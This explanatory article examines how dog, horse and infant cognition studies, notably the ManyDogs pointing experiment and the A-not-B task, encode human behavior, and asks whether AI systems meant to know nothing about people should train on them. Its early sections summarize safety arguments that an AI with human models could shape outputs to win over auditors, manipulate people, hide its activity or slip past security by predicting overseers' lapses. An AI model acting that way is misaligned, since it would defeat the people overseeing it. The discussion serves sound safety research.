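# Human behavior in dog, horse and other domestic-animal cognition research, and whether an AI kept ignorant of people should be trained on it

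## Why data about dogs and horses could matter to an AI meant to know nothing about people

Research on domestic-animal cognition examines how dogs, horses, cats, goats and other domestic species perceive, remember and make decisions. Much of this work tests how the animals interpret human behavior. An experimenter points at a bowl, turns her back, smiles or speaks in an angry voice, and her colleagues record how the animal responds. Because human behavior is the stimulus, the record describes a person as well as an animal.

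The human behavior in animal cognition research is normally a detail of method. It matters for AI because some safety researchers have proposed building systems that never learn to model people. A human model is anything inside an AI system that lets it predict what people want, believe, notice or do. A domain-restricted system is an AI that learns only from chosen subjects, with knowledge of people deliberately left out. Its builders would exclude novels, newspapers and psychology journals at once, but zoology looks far more harmless, and they could easily include a paper on horse behavior along with it.

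### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argued that safety researchers should put more effort into AI systems meant to know nothing about people. In most proposals they surveyed, an AI would instead learn what people want from their stated preferences, behavior or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant start from the gap between what people want on reflection and what they approve of when time and information are short, since a model of human approval captures only the latter.

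Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers ask an advanced AI for a design, running it in a sandbox on invented city data and then on stranger data. The designs look sensible and come with arguments and metrics, and the engineers must decide whether to build one. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, because the AI could not have aimed to make it look good. If it does have such a model, it may have partly optimized the design to win over reviewers, whose judgment is the only test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, where the higher the score gets, the worse it measures how well the student understands the subject.

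They call the missing ingredient an independent audit, and they describe it in terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Let X be the AI's output and Y the auditors' judgment. H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Human modeling raises the mutual information between X and Y, H(X) − H(X | Y), which makes the audit less independent. Some of that shared information is welcome, because competent auditors ought to approve of good designs. The harmful part comes from the AI's knowledge of the auditors rather than its knowledge of trains.

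Keeping an AI ignorant of people does not entirely remove the problem. When auditors reject a flawed design and engineers debug it and try again, the cycle gradually favors systems that pass audits. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside training, because it acts between versions of a system and much less often.

Their other large worry is ordinary software bugs. Engineers might have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, and a faulty system whose behavior depends on human preferences seems more dangerous than one whose goal is to solve puzzles. In the simplest example, a flipped sign makes a system pursue what people hate instead of what they like. OpenAI later had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. A change to the code reversed the reward, and the same bug reversed the penalty that normally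 keeps the text close to natural language. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce nothing else, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. A model with no information about the raters' dislikes could not have failed in that way.

The argument is strongest for manipulation. A good psychological model could help a system that is hiding its activity or trying to get past its security predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write, though they support this with argument and not experiment. Developers who build human models deliberately have raised a similar concern. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes a framework for making language models imitate human patterns of thought, including deference to authority, reciprocity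 and conformity. Its ethical statement advises against using the resulting models in automated negotiation or political messaging, as a precaution and not because of a finding of harm.

Kumar and Garrabrant also raise more speculative concerns. An AI that accurately encodes human values gives outsiders something to threaten. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Predicting the behavior of agents might also produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they think this raises the risk only slightly.

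They acknowledge that nobody has shown how to use a superb theorem prover to bring about a better future without telling it something about what people value. They also concede that "even seemingly 'independent' tasks leak at least a little information" about the human motives behind them. A transit system exists for passengers, for example, and an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever designed it. An experiment built around a person's gestures presumably leaks a good deal more, and the practical issue is how much and what sort of information it leaks.

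They also hold that builders should either do human modeling very well, if it is a good idea, or not do it at all, if it is a bad one. So the choice belongs near the start of a design. They think an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video.

### STEM AI and the problem of oversight

Hubinger (2020) describes a more concrete version of the idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. During training, they would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computation, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger hopes that a model without detailed knowledge of human behavior would be far less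 able to trick its developers.

He does not claim that subject matter alone makes the model safe. The best possible STEM AI would probably still develop goals that put it at odds with humans, such as acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any task. Safety would therefore depend on training never producing such a system in practice. Leaving people out of the training data might make this easier, because a system that models agents tends to become more agent-like itself. Even a model that considers only problems inside its sandbox could create a second model that considers the world outside.

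Hubinger thinks STEM AI could bring enormous economic gains and help cure major illnesses through advances in protein folding and nanotechnology. But it is the only one of his 11 proposals that cannot help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because that requires thinking about people. It might even give the world technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

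A strict version of Hubinger's plan would exclude dog research. Such research becomes a problem when a builder adds biology to the curriculum for medical or ecological uses. Neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor Hubinger discusses studies of how animals read people, so applying their arguments to those studies is an inference.

The main objection to keeping an AI ignorant of people is that supervising it teaches it about its supervisors. An AI could be trained to predict protein structures in two ways. In one, a program scores each prediction against a measured structure, and the score holds little information about people. In the other, a scientist reads the AI's intermediate reasoning and marks which steps are sound. Her marks reflect what she finds clear, what she distrusts and what she fails to notice, so an AI that learns from them learns something about her. Yet checking the reasoning is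 one of the better hopes for catching a system that reaches correct answers by dangerous means, and builders who give it up to keep the AI ignorant may lose more safety than they gain.

Defenders of keeping an AI ignorant of people reply that a ban on the topic may be enforceable even if a ban on bad intentions is not. With good enough tools, an overseer might learn to distinguish computation about transistors from computation about people. It looks much harder to tell whether a system is predicting a person to help her or to deceive her, because both draw on the same knowledge. If that is right, material that mixes people with other subjects deserves more attention than its volume would suggest. This includes a paper about a horse watching a groom, since the study is designed around both the animal and the person.

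Two further objections limit what the approach could achieve even if it worked. First, each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviors a system might settle on, so a system without that information is harder to direct toward anything valuable. Second, a very capable system with its own goals would have every reason to study people once it came across them, and it might learn fast. On that view, leaving people out of the data makes moderately superhuman systems safer but helps much less with more capable ones. Human modeling is then better treated as a matter of degree, with physics near the low end and marketing near the high end.

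An AI can be made less dangerous without restricting its knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. They describe agency as depending on intelligence, the ability to act and the drive toward goals, and argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design removes goals but keeps knowledge of people, whose behavior the AI should explain rather than imitate. They also discuss narrow systems that learn from limited data for a single task, and judge that some of these might operate safely, though with some risk. A study of dogs following a pointing hand would be ordinary evidence for a Scientist AI, and only a builder who relies on an AI's ignorance of people has a reason to exclude it.

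Today's general-purpose models are far from ignorant of people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and more than a billion images, some of them showing people. It also says that the company's crawler drew on academic and research repositories. OpenAI gives the same range of text for the newer GPT-6 Astra and again lists human-generated text among the sources. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a mix that includes public information from the internet. Such collections very likely already contain papers on dogs and horses, along with nearly everything people have published about themselves, so deleting those papers would barely change what the models can predict about humans. Cleaning up an ordinary collection afterward is also difficult.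 *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that developers can hardly be sure they have removed every instance of unwanted material. The question here therefore concerns a system whose builders choose its data differently from the start.

### What a study of animals and people contains

In most experiments in the field, a person gives a signal and researchers measure the animal's response. In the object-choice task, for instance, a person gives a cue and the animal picks one of two or more containers. Other experiments vary a person's gaze direction, facial expression or tone of voice, and measure where the animal looks, how close it comes or how fast its heart beats. To learn what the animal makes of the signal, researchers usually keep the signal as consistent as they can, training the experimenter to make the same movement at the same distance for the same number of seconds.

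"Data from a dog study" can therefore mean several different things. Take a single trial in which a woman kneels between two bowls, calls a dog's name and points to the bowl on her left. At least five layers of information surround it:

- The human signal is the woman's action: her call, her outstretched arm, the direction of her eyes. The written protocol describes it, often down to which hand she uses.
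- The animal's response is the dog's choice and perhaps the seconds it took. In a spreadsheet this may be no more than a column of lefts and rights.
- The prose and theory of the paper explain why anyone ran the trial. An introduction may discuss how people use pointing to share attention, how children come to understand it, or what people expect of their pets.
- The raw video or sound captures everything in range of the camera and microphone, including the woman's posture, her hesitation before a trial and the owner holding the leash.
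- Facts about owners and handlers come from questionnaires and background forms, and can cover age, personality, training methods and feelings about the dog.

A builder could train the AI on some parts of a study and leave out others. A study's spreadsheet of choices and its introduction, for example, differ greatly in what they would teach an AI about people.

Knowledge of humans can be direct or indirect. Direct knowledge describes people themselves and would help predict them in a new situation. For example, people tend to look at an object before they reach for it, whether they are in a kitchen or a workshop. Indirect knowledge is information about animals from which something about people could be inferred.

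A dog's choices can carry information about a person's actions, though the number of bits can be misleading. Suppose the woman tosses a fair coin to decide which bowl to point at, and the dog goes to that bowl in 75 percent of trials, whichever side it is on. Before anyone looks at the dog, the uncertainty about her gesture is 1 bit. Knowing the dog's choice reduces it to about 0.81 bits, so the choice carries roughly 0.19 bits of information about what she did. A perfectly obedient dog would supply the full bit, and a dog choosing at random would supply none.

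So the column of lefts and rights does contain information about a human, even though no human appears in it. But that information concerns the outcome of a coin toss, so it would not help anyone predict another person, or the same woman an hour later. If the data also recorded where the food was, they might reveal that some creature's outstretched arm reliably marks where food is hidden. From this an AI could begin to infer that the creature knows things and communicates them to others. How far it would get from animal data alone is an empirical question. Mutual information cannot settle it, because it measures the amount of information regardless of whether that information is useful elsewhere.

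Three questions help sort the cases. They apply to each layer separately, since the answers can differ between a study's spreadsheet and its video.

The human behavior in these studies can be scripted or unscripted. A scripted signal is an action that the experimenter performs according to a written protocol. It shows what the researchers decided to do, which may be a stiff and simplified version of everyday behavior. An unscripted signal is behavior that nobody planned but that the study records or discovers, such as a handler unknowingly tensing up near the correct container. Unscripted behavior reveals more about people because it shows how they act when they are not following instructions.

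Human behavior in these studies can be the thing measured or only a tool for testing the animal. When a researcher varies a gesture to test a horse, the gesture is equipment, much like a lamp or a buzzer, and the results describe the horse. When a researcher counts how often owners praise their dogs, the results describe the owners. Many studies do both, and a paper's title is a poor guide to which one dominates.

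For a builder who fears manipulation, the most important question is whether the information would help predict people elsewhere, because a system could exploit only knowledge that still holds when it meets someone new. A record that one experimenter pointed left on the fourth trial is accurate information about a human, but it wouldn't help predict anyone's behavior outside that room. A finding that people unintentionally reveal what they expect through small head movements would also apply to card players, job interviewers and the staff who supervise an AI.

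## Pointing: the ManyDogs study of 455 dogs

Dogs' skill at following a pointing hand is one of the earliest findings in modern dog research, and it drew many scientists to the field. They usually study it with the object-choice task, in which they hide food in one of two or more containers and then give the dog a cue. With two containers, a dog that ignores the cue finds the food half the time, so researchers look for scores reliably above 50 percent. From the late 1990s on, dogs passed this test with points, gazes and markers as cues, and they seemed to do better than chimpanzees, according to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*. But most of the studies tested a few dozen dogs at most, and each laboratory had its own way of pointing.

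To see whether the result would hold up across laboratories and in a large sample, the ManyDogs Project, an international group of canine researchers, tested 704 dogs at 20 sites using one gesture and the same script (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023, *ManyDogs 1*). The group published both the script and the dogs' choices, so we can compare what an AI would learn about people from each.

### One trial

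The experimenter kneels behind a line on the floor, and a handler holds the dog about 1.35 meters in front of the line. The experimenter puts two identical cups in the middle of the line and stands a small screen in front of them, so the dog can see her but not the cups. Both cups have a treat taped inside, so smell is a poor guide. She shows the dog another treat, lowers it behind the screen and lifts both cups at once, covering the treat with one. Then she removes the screen and slides the cups 1 meter apart while looking at the midpoint between them.

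Starting with her hands back on her thighs, she moves one hand across her body to point toward the cup on the opposite side, which researchers call a contralateral point. Her hand takes 1 second to get there, stays still for 2 seconds and takes 1 second to return. Her fingertip stops about 30 centimeters from the cup, or about 20 according to the more detailed instructions in the supplement. Her chest keeps facing forward and her expression stays neutral. She looks at the floor for a second and says "now" in a flat voice, and the handler lets go of the leash with an "okay!" The dog has 25 seconds to touch a cup with its snout or a front paw, and it eats the treat only if it picks the right cup.

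Only her gaze and voice differ between the conditions. An ostensive cue is a signal, such as eye contact or calling a name, that shows a message is meant for the receiver. In the ostensive condition, she looks at the dog and says its name and "look!" in the high voice people use with pets, once as she shows the treat and again before she points. She also keeps eye contact while she points. In the non-ostensive condition, she looks down throughout and clears her throat at the same two moments, which should catch the dog's attention without addressing it.

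Each dog completed eight trials with ostensive cues and eight without, in separate blocks, and the teams varied which block came first. Four odor-control trials followed, with clean cups and no pointing, to check whether dogs could smell the food. To keep the gesture uniform, every site sent videos of its experimenter to the project's administrators, who replied with corrections. This worked only in part, as handlers at 12 of the 20 sites kept their eyes open when the script required them to close them.

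### A very weak effect

The main analysis covers 455 dogs. Another 235 did not finish, and experimenters' mistakes spoiled the sessions of 14 more. The 455 dogs chose correctly in 53 percent of trials with ostensive cues and 52 percent without, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 51 to 54 percent in both cases. In the odor control they scored 51 percent, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

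With so many dogs, even 52 percent is statistically above chance, but a dog that chooses correctly 53 percent of the time finds the food an average of 4.24 times in eight trials, compared with 4 for a dog that guesses. Eye contact and a friendly voice made no detectable difference, and a supplementary Bayesian analysis favored "no difference" by roughly 30 to 1. Only one of the 20 sites found a difference between the conditions. A dog's age, sex and trainability score from an owner survey did not predict how well it did.

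Many dogs seem to have settled on a favorite side instead. About 78 percent of the dogs favored one side by more than 10 percentage points, although all had willingly visited both sides during practice. Espinosa and colleagues also compared each dog's performance on odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. A dog that is good at following pointing should do well on both, but the correlation was only 0.07.

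In a pilot experiment with the same procedure, 61 dogs at a laboratory in Vienna scored 60 percent with ostensive cues and 53 percent without, and only the first figure was clearly above chance. The larger study did not reproduce this pattern, which is what one would expect if dogs follow a point because they recognize it as a message for them.

### Why earlier dogs did better

In the 1998 experiment by Miklósi, Polgárdi and colleagues, one of the first in the field, the experimenters showed a dog where the food was whenever it chose wrongly, so it could learn during the experiment. McKinley and Sambrook report that the dogs used pointing, nodding and bowing immediately and learned to use head turns and glances during the experiment. In 2012, Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues tested 26 dogs with a brief cross-body point much like the ManyDogs one, while the experimenter looked back and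 forth between the dog and the cup. The dogs chose correctly about 72 percent of the time. A 2021 study by Emily Bray and her colleagues found that even young puppies follow a point. ManyDogs took most of its distances and timings from Bray's earlier work.

The ManyDogs team suspects that its gesture contributed to the dogs' poor performance, because the experimenter never looked at the cup she was pointing to and the point itself may have been hard to notice. But the gesture cannot be the whole explanation, because dogs chose correctly about 70 percent of the time in two earlier studies, with 15 and 46 dogs, that also used a cross-body point without a glance at the target. Those studies made the task harder in most respects. The fingertip was 120 centimeters from the cup, the dogs stood about 2 meters away, and the gesture lasted 1 second. The Vienna dogs also did better with the same gesture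 that failed elsewhere.

Publication bias is another possible explanation. ManyDogs was a registered report, so a journal accepted the plan before the team collected the main data. Espinosa and colleagues cite a survey of the psychology literature in which 44 percent of registered reports had positive findings, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. If journals mostly print successes, the published scores for pointing will be too high. Publication bias probably explains some of the gap, but the Vienna pilot was also preregistered, and its confidence interval of 55 to 65 percent does not overlap the main study's.

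The dogs and the circumstances also differed. A third of the ManyDogs animals dropped out, compared with none in one of the studies that found 70 percent, although laboratories count dropouts differently. Several teams thought that dogs arrived more anxious than before the COVID-19 pandemic, and some experimenters wore masks. Twenty teams will also perform the same script in slightly different ways, while people in a single laboratory may not notice the experimenter's habits drifting. The data do not show which of these differences mattered, but they suggest that "dogs follow pointing" was too broad a claim and that much depends on who points and how.

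### Message or habit

Brian Hare, Kaminski and others hold that dogs understand pointing as a person's attempt to tell them something. Clive Wynne, Monique Udell and others hold that dogs may simply learn to associate human hands with food, which would not require any idea of what the person intends. Both camps accept that dogs can respond to human gestures. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs*, describe dogs as responding to social cues much as a human child does, and as far more sensitive to them than chimpanzees are.

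Much of the evidence for the communicative view concerns domestication. In *The domestication of social cognition in dogs* (2002), Hare, Brown and colleagues found that wolves raised by people did not show the skill, while puppies only a few weeks old did, even those with little human contact. They concluded that over many generations people had selected dogs for an ability to communicate with humans. Harvard Magazine's *Best Friend Bests Chimp* (2003) reported that the sample was 32 puppies between nine and 26 weeks old, and that Hare considered the ability innate. *The early ontogeny of human-dog communication* (2007) found that even six-week-old puppies readily used every human cue the researchers gave them.

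Foxes provide further support. *Reassessing shelter dogs' use of human communicative cues in the standard object-choice task* mentions silver foxes that scientists domesticated over several generations, whose puppies did as well as dog puppies and better than ordinary fox puppies. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021) compared dog and wolf puppies aged 5 to 18 weeks. The dogs read human gestures better and made more eye contact, but the two species did about equally well on nonsocial memory tests.

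Those who favor learning have answers to most of this. Kaminski (2011) acknowledged that wolves also follow points after a period of learning or special training, for instance with a clicker. Wolves may also fail because they aren't paying attention to the handler, whether or not they could understand the point. Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, noticed that wolves took longer to make eye contact and struggled more with the handler, and that wolf pups bit her more often before they paid attention.

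Bray and her colleagues found that differences between puppies in following a point were highly heritable, but their study met a similar objection. A reply, *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, points out that in their test the hand stayed in place, close to the target, while the puppy chose. A puppy could solve the task by heading for whatever was near the finger, an effect called local enhancement. Wolf puppies and goats can do about as well on this sort of task. The objection applies less to studies that used brief, distant points, because the hand is gone before the dog moves.

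Breeding and experience may both help dogs follow points. In *Use of human given cues by domestic dogs* (2000), McKinley and Sambrook found that trained gundogs followed points better than pets did, which suggests that dogs learn the skill. Gundog breeds also did better than other breeds, which suggests that it is partly inherited. Even if the skill is inherited, evolution could have given dogs a strong attraction to human hands without any understanding of what hands are for.

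ManyDogs addressed the question of understanding more directly. Kaminski's team had found in 2012 that dogs followed a point when the experimenter made eye contact, but did no better than chance when she looked at her arm. The dogs even followed her point when she had her back turned, if she spoke in a high-pitched voice. Human children also seem to need such signals before they treat a point as informative. A later study found that dogs followed a point only if eye contact and the dog's name came before it. But clapping beforehand also seemed to help, so the cues may only make the dog more alert.

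In the registered plan for *ManyDogs 1*, Espinosa, Bray and colleagues set out how they would interpret each result. If dogs followed only the ostensive point, that would support the communicative view. If the conditions produced the same result, dogs might have learned to connect the gesture with a reward.

The two conditions produced the same result, but the team did not conclude that the learning account was correct. Dogs hardly followed the point in either condition, so there was little point-following for eye contact to improve. A dog that had learned to expect treats near a pointing hand should have followed it much more often than 52 percent of the time. The same problem affects the proposal that dogs obey a point as a command. Trainability did not predict success, but a response this weak would have hidden most patterns.

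Even if the dogs had followed only the friendly point, Wynne could have attributed this to pets learning that good things happen after someone calls their name. Scientists who had tested 455 dogs and knew exactly what the experimenter was doing could not tell from the dogs' choices whether they grasped her intentions. An AI that saw only those choices would find it much harder to work out that the experimenter had intentions at all.

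### How many bits a choice carries

In terms of mutual information, a dog that follows 75 percent of points reveals about 0.19 bits per choice, and the same calculation works for the ManyDogs animals. If the experimenter points left and right equally often, and a dog is correct with probability p on either side, each choice carries 1 − H(p) bits about the side she pointed to, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

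For p = 0.53, H(p) is about 0.9974, which leaves 0.0026 bits per choice. It therefore takes about 385 choices to accumulate one bit.

| Whose choices | Share correct | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|
| ManyDogs, without ostensive cues | 0.52 | 0.0012 |
| ManyDogs, with ostensive cues | 0.53 | 0.0026 |
| Vienna pilot, with ostensive cues | 0.60 | 0.029 |
| Kaminski's 2012 dogs, with eye contact | 0.72 | 0.14 |
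| A perfect dog | 1.00 | 1 |

The information in each choice grows roughly with the square of the distance between the dog's accuracy and chance, which is 50 percent. A choice by a dog that is correct 60 percent of the time therefore carries about 11 times as much information as a choice by a dog that is correct 53 percent of the time.

The 455 dogs made 3,640 choices in each condition, or 7,280 in all. Multiplying by the bits per choice gives about 9.5 bits with ostensive cues and 4.2 without, so the whole experiment yields roughly 14 bits about where people pointed, as much information as 14 tosses of a fair coin. This estimate is rough because the true accuracy could lie anywhere in the confidence intervals. The total would be about 2 bits if accuracy were 51 percent in both conditions, and about 34 bits if it were 54 percent.

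The calculation also rests on three assumptions:

- The two sides are equally likely. This held almost perfectly, since the food was on the right in 49.9 percent of trials.
- Errors are symmetric, so that a dog is as reliable when the experimenter points left as when she points right. This was plainly false for many individual dogs. Take one that goes right in 93 percent of trials when she points right and in 87 percent when she points left. It is correct 53 percent of the time overall, yet each choice carries about 0.007 bits, nearly three times the figure in the table, because its rare trips to the left are informative.
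- All dogs are equally accurate. If half of them scored 56 percent and the other half guessed, the average would still be 53 percent, but the information would double for anyone who knew which dogs were which. The low correlation between odd and even trials gives little sign of such a split, though dogs that did well in one condition did tend to do somewhat better in the other.

So the true figure may be a few times larger than 14 bits. Even 140 bits would be far less than the information in one page of text, and other considerations matter more to someone building the AI than the size of the total.

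### What a perfect dog would reveal

If all 455 dogs had followed every point, their choices would match the experimenter's schedule of sides exactly. At 1 bit per choice, the table would seem to contain 7,280 bits of information about human behavior.

Most of those bits are redundant, because the experimenters didn't choose where to point but read the sides off one of four coding sheets that the organizers had prepared. Four sheets with 16 sides each hold at most 64 bits. They actually hold fewer, because the food never stayed on the same side for more than two trials in a row, and only 68 of the 256 possible orders of eight sides satisfy that rule. For someone who already has the sheets, a perfect dog's 16 choices reveal only which sheet its experimenter was using, which is 2 bits. The total for 455 perfect dogs is therefore at most 64 + (455 × 2) = 974 bits.

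Moreover, all of it would describe a list that someone drew up before the first dog arrived. The list does not depend on what any experimenter wanted, believed or noticed, so it would not help an AI predict anyone, just as the result of a coin toss would not. The dogs' choices contain no trace of the experimenter's eyes, voice or hand speed. They would look the same if a motor had swung a wooden arrow toward the cup, provided that dogs followed arrows equally well.

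The way researchers store the dogs' choices can reduce the information further. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes a file with 704 rows, one for each dog, and 210 variables. For the pointing trials, it records whether the dog chose the baited cup. If a correct choice is equally likely on either side, a column of "correct" and "incorrect" gives no information about left and right. A reader would need the schedule to work out the sides, and the schedule already shows where the experimenter pointed. The file also holds owners' answers about themselves and their dogs, from which a reader can learn far more about people than from the trial results.

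The written protocol, by contrast, describes the gesture in full, including which hand the experimenter moves, how fast and how far, and with what expression, exact words and tone of voice. An AI could learn from it what the experimenter did in every trial without seeing any data from a dog. But the gesture is scripted and rather stiff. Someone showing a friend where the keys are will normally look toward them, and will not return her hand to her thigh after exactly 2 seconds. Knowing the protocol would therefore help an AI predict ManyDogs experimenters but few other people.

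A domain-restricted system would learn more about people from the few lines of precautions in the protocol than from all 7,280 choices. Experimenters must look at the floor while the dog chooses, so that their gaze does not give away the answer. They should keep a soft bend in the elbow, because otherwise the shoulders tend to turn toward the target. They must not reach out to help before the dog has touched a cup, since moving early could give the dog a cue. These rules exist because people reveal what they know through their eyes, shoulders and hands, even when they are trying not to, and this holds well beyond the laboratory.

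## Hidden toys: dogs and human infants given the same test

In the ManyDogs study, people only gave the signals and held the leash. A group of mostly Hungarian researchers had earlier given the same test to dogs, wolves and human infants, so some of their subjects were people.

The test is the A-not-B task, made famous by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. While an infant watches, an adult hides a toy in one of two identical places, A, and the infant reaches for it. After several rounds, the adult hides the toy in the other place, B, again in full view. Infants between 8 and 12 months old often still reach for A. Psychologists have usually attributed this mistake to immature memory or weak control over a movement that worked before. But Dunn and Bremner (2019) point out in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* that infants make the same mistake when the toy lies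 uncovered at B, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

József Topál, who led the Hungarian work, suspected that infants keep looking in A because of how the adult behaves. The adult talks to the infant and catches its eye while hiding the toy, so the infant may mistake the game for a lesson that toys go in A.

### Three ways to hide a toy

Topál (2009), in *Kutya és ember párhuzamok* ("Dog and human parallels"), describes how his team tested this idea. An experimenter hid a toy four times at A and then three times at B for 10-month-old infants, in three groups of 14:

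- In the communicative condition, she faced the infant, rattled the toy, spoke to the infant and made eye contact. While putting the toy in A, she looked back and forth between the toy and the infant.
- In the non-communicative condition, she sat turned 90 degrees away and neither looked at the infant nor spoke. Only the noise of the toy held the infant's attention.
- In the non-social condition, she stayed behind a curtain and moved the equipment with a thin fishing line.

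The team then ran much the same experiment with adult pet dogs, in three groups of 12. Topal, Erdőhegyi and colleagues (2009) report the dogs' error rates in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*, and Dunn and Bremner give the infants'.

| Condition | Infants' errors at B | Dogs' errors at B |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative | 81% | 75% |
| Non-communicative | 48% | 39% |
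| Non-social | 41% | 17% |

With 12 dogs searching three times each, their percentages correspond to 27, 14 and 6 wrong searches out of 36. The dogs had no trouble with the game itself, since they nearly always found the toy at A, no matter how the experimenter had hidden it.

The researchers also compared 12 dogs with 10 hand-raised wolves. They used food instead of a toy and tested every animal in both the communicative and the non-social condition. The dogs again made many errors when the experimenter communicated, while the wolves rarely made any in either condition. Topal and colleagues concluded that dogs and humans had separately evolved a similar sensitivity to human signals.

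In another test, one person hid the object at A and a different person hid it at B. The infants kept choosing A as often as before, as if the rule applied no matter who was there. The dogs made the error of choosing A less often with the new person. Topál took this to mean that dogs treat the demonstration as an instruction from one individual, which they feel compelled to follow while that individual is present.

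### What the critics said

*Science*, which had published the study, printed two objections in 2010, both titled *Comment on "Differential Sensitivity to Human Communication in Dogs, Wolves, and Human Infants"*. Fiset (2010) argued that the search task was atypical and that the non-social condition was an inadequate control. Marshall-Pescini, Passalacqua and colleagues (2010) thought local enhancement could explain the dogs' errors, because the experimenter's attention to A might simply draw them there.

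Topál's own description of the infant experiment gives some support to the complaint about the task. When the experimenter hid the toy at A, she communicated throughout. At B she communicated only at the start of the trial and then just rattled the toy, so A got more of her attention than B did.

In *Response to comments on "Differential Sensitivity to Human Communication"*, Topál, Miklósi and colleagues (2010) accepted that attention and local enhancement play a part, but presented new evidence that sensitivity to human communication also contributes.

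A later experiment by members of the same group, reported in *Why Do Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Commit the A-not-B Search Error?* (Sümegi, Vargáné Kis and colleagues, 2014), varied the signals at A separately in the two phases of the test. Signals at A were crucial during the B trials but not during the A trials. Dogs made the error even when they hadn't watched anyone repeatedly hide the toy at A, so those dogs couldn't have learned from such repetition that toys belong there. Sümegi and colleagues attributed the error partly to a "ready-to-obey" attitude, which fits Topál's interpretation of the new-person test but makes it hard to see the dogs as pupils.

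In *Generalize or Personalize*, Hertel, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014) identified a weakness in the new-person test itself. When one experimenter replaces another, someone leaves the room, and that interruption alone might make a dog drop the rule. In their experiment, a woman stood over the nearer of two dishes of food and told the dog, "This is mine!" The 39 dogs took the forbidden food more often if she left for five seconds and came back, or if a second person replaced her, than if she stayed. Since this test used a prohibition and no hidden toy, it does not prove that an interruption caused the earlier result, but it makes that explanation plausible.

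The most recent test gave mixed results. Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz (2025), in *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?*, tested 75 dogs from cooperative breeds, such as herding dogs, which work under a person's close direction, and independent breeds, such as sled dogs, which mostly do not. The experimenter either called the dog's name in a lively voice or recited a short poem in a flat one, and hid the reward in the order A, A, B, B, A. On the first B trial, cooperative dogs that heard the poem still found the reward more often than chance, while the other three groups fell to chance. The independent dogs that heard the poem made the most errors, apparently because they had stopped watching. A lively voice may therefore produce the error in some dogs and inattention in others, and the error alone does not show which was the cause.

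The infant results are also open to dispute. Dunn and Bremner note that error rates of 48 and 41 percent are about what guessing would produce. Infants who faced a silent adult sitting sideways may have been too puzzled to search properly. If so, removing the communication did not make them more accurate.

Dunn and Bremner therefore kept the usual set-up and changed only where the experimenter looked. They tested 48 nine-month-olds in three groups of 16. On the first B trial, 13 of the 16 infants searched wrongly when she looked straight ahead, compared with 10 when she looked at B. Over all the B trials, these groups averaged 2.75 and 1.31 errors respectively. Her gaze helped, but most infants still got the first trial wrong, so misreading the adult is unlikely to be the only cause. Another result supports the idea that infants expect help from adults. When the experimenter looked at A and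 an infant found the toy at B anyway, the infant tended to look back at her. Infants in the other two groups never did this after finding the toy.

### The theory behind the test

The idea that infants mistake the hiding game for a lesson comes from natural pedagogy, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory. It addresses a problem that any learner faces. Someone who watches a neighbor crack one nut with a stone needs to learn how to crack nuts in general. Other animals manage this slowly, by watching many times. Topál mentions that young chimpanzees watch their mothers for more than three and a half years before they start using stones on nuts, and take several more years to master the skill. Human tools are harder still to learn about, because a child often cannot see what they are for or why they work.

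According to Csibra and Gergely, human communication gives children a shortcut to learning. An adult first gives an ostensive cue, such as eye contact or the singsong voice people use with babies, and then looks or points at something. The child assumes that the demonstration applies in other situations too, and remembers it without having to understand it.

Topál cites several infant studies in support. Newborns prefer faces that look at them to faces that look away. Six-month-olds follow an adult's glance toward an object only if the adult has first made eye contact or spoken to them. In another study, nine-month-olds saw an object whose position or appearance later changed. If an adult had presented it with communicative signals, the infants noticed a change in its color or shape and overlooked a change in its position. Without the signals, they did the reverse. An object usually keeps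 its appearance but not its position, so the infants seem to have stored what would be worth knowing later.

In a related experiment on pointing, *One-year-olds comprehend the communicative intentions behind gestures in a hiding game*, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) tested 60 children aged 14, 18 and 24 months. An adult hid a toy in one of two containers without the child seeing which, called the child's name and then pointed or gazed meaningfully at the right one. To succeed, the child had to follow the gesture and also work out that it had something to do with the missing toy.

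In the ManyDogs paper, Espinosa and colleagues cite this experiment for their rule that children need ostensive cues before they follow a point. They state the rule in one sentence, without mentioning the 60 children or the details of the game.

### The table and the text

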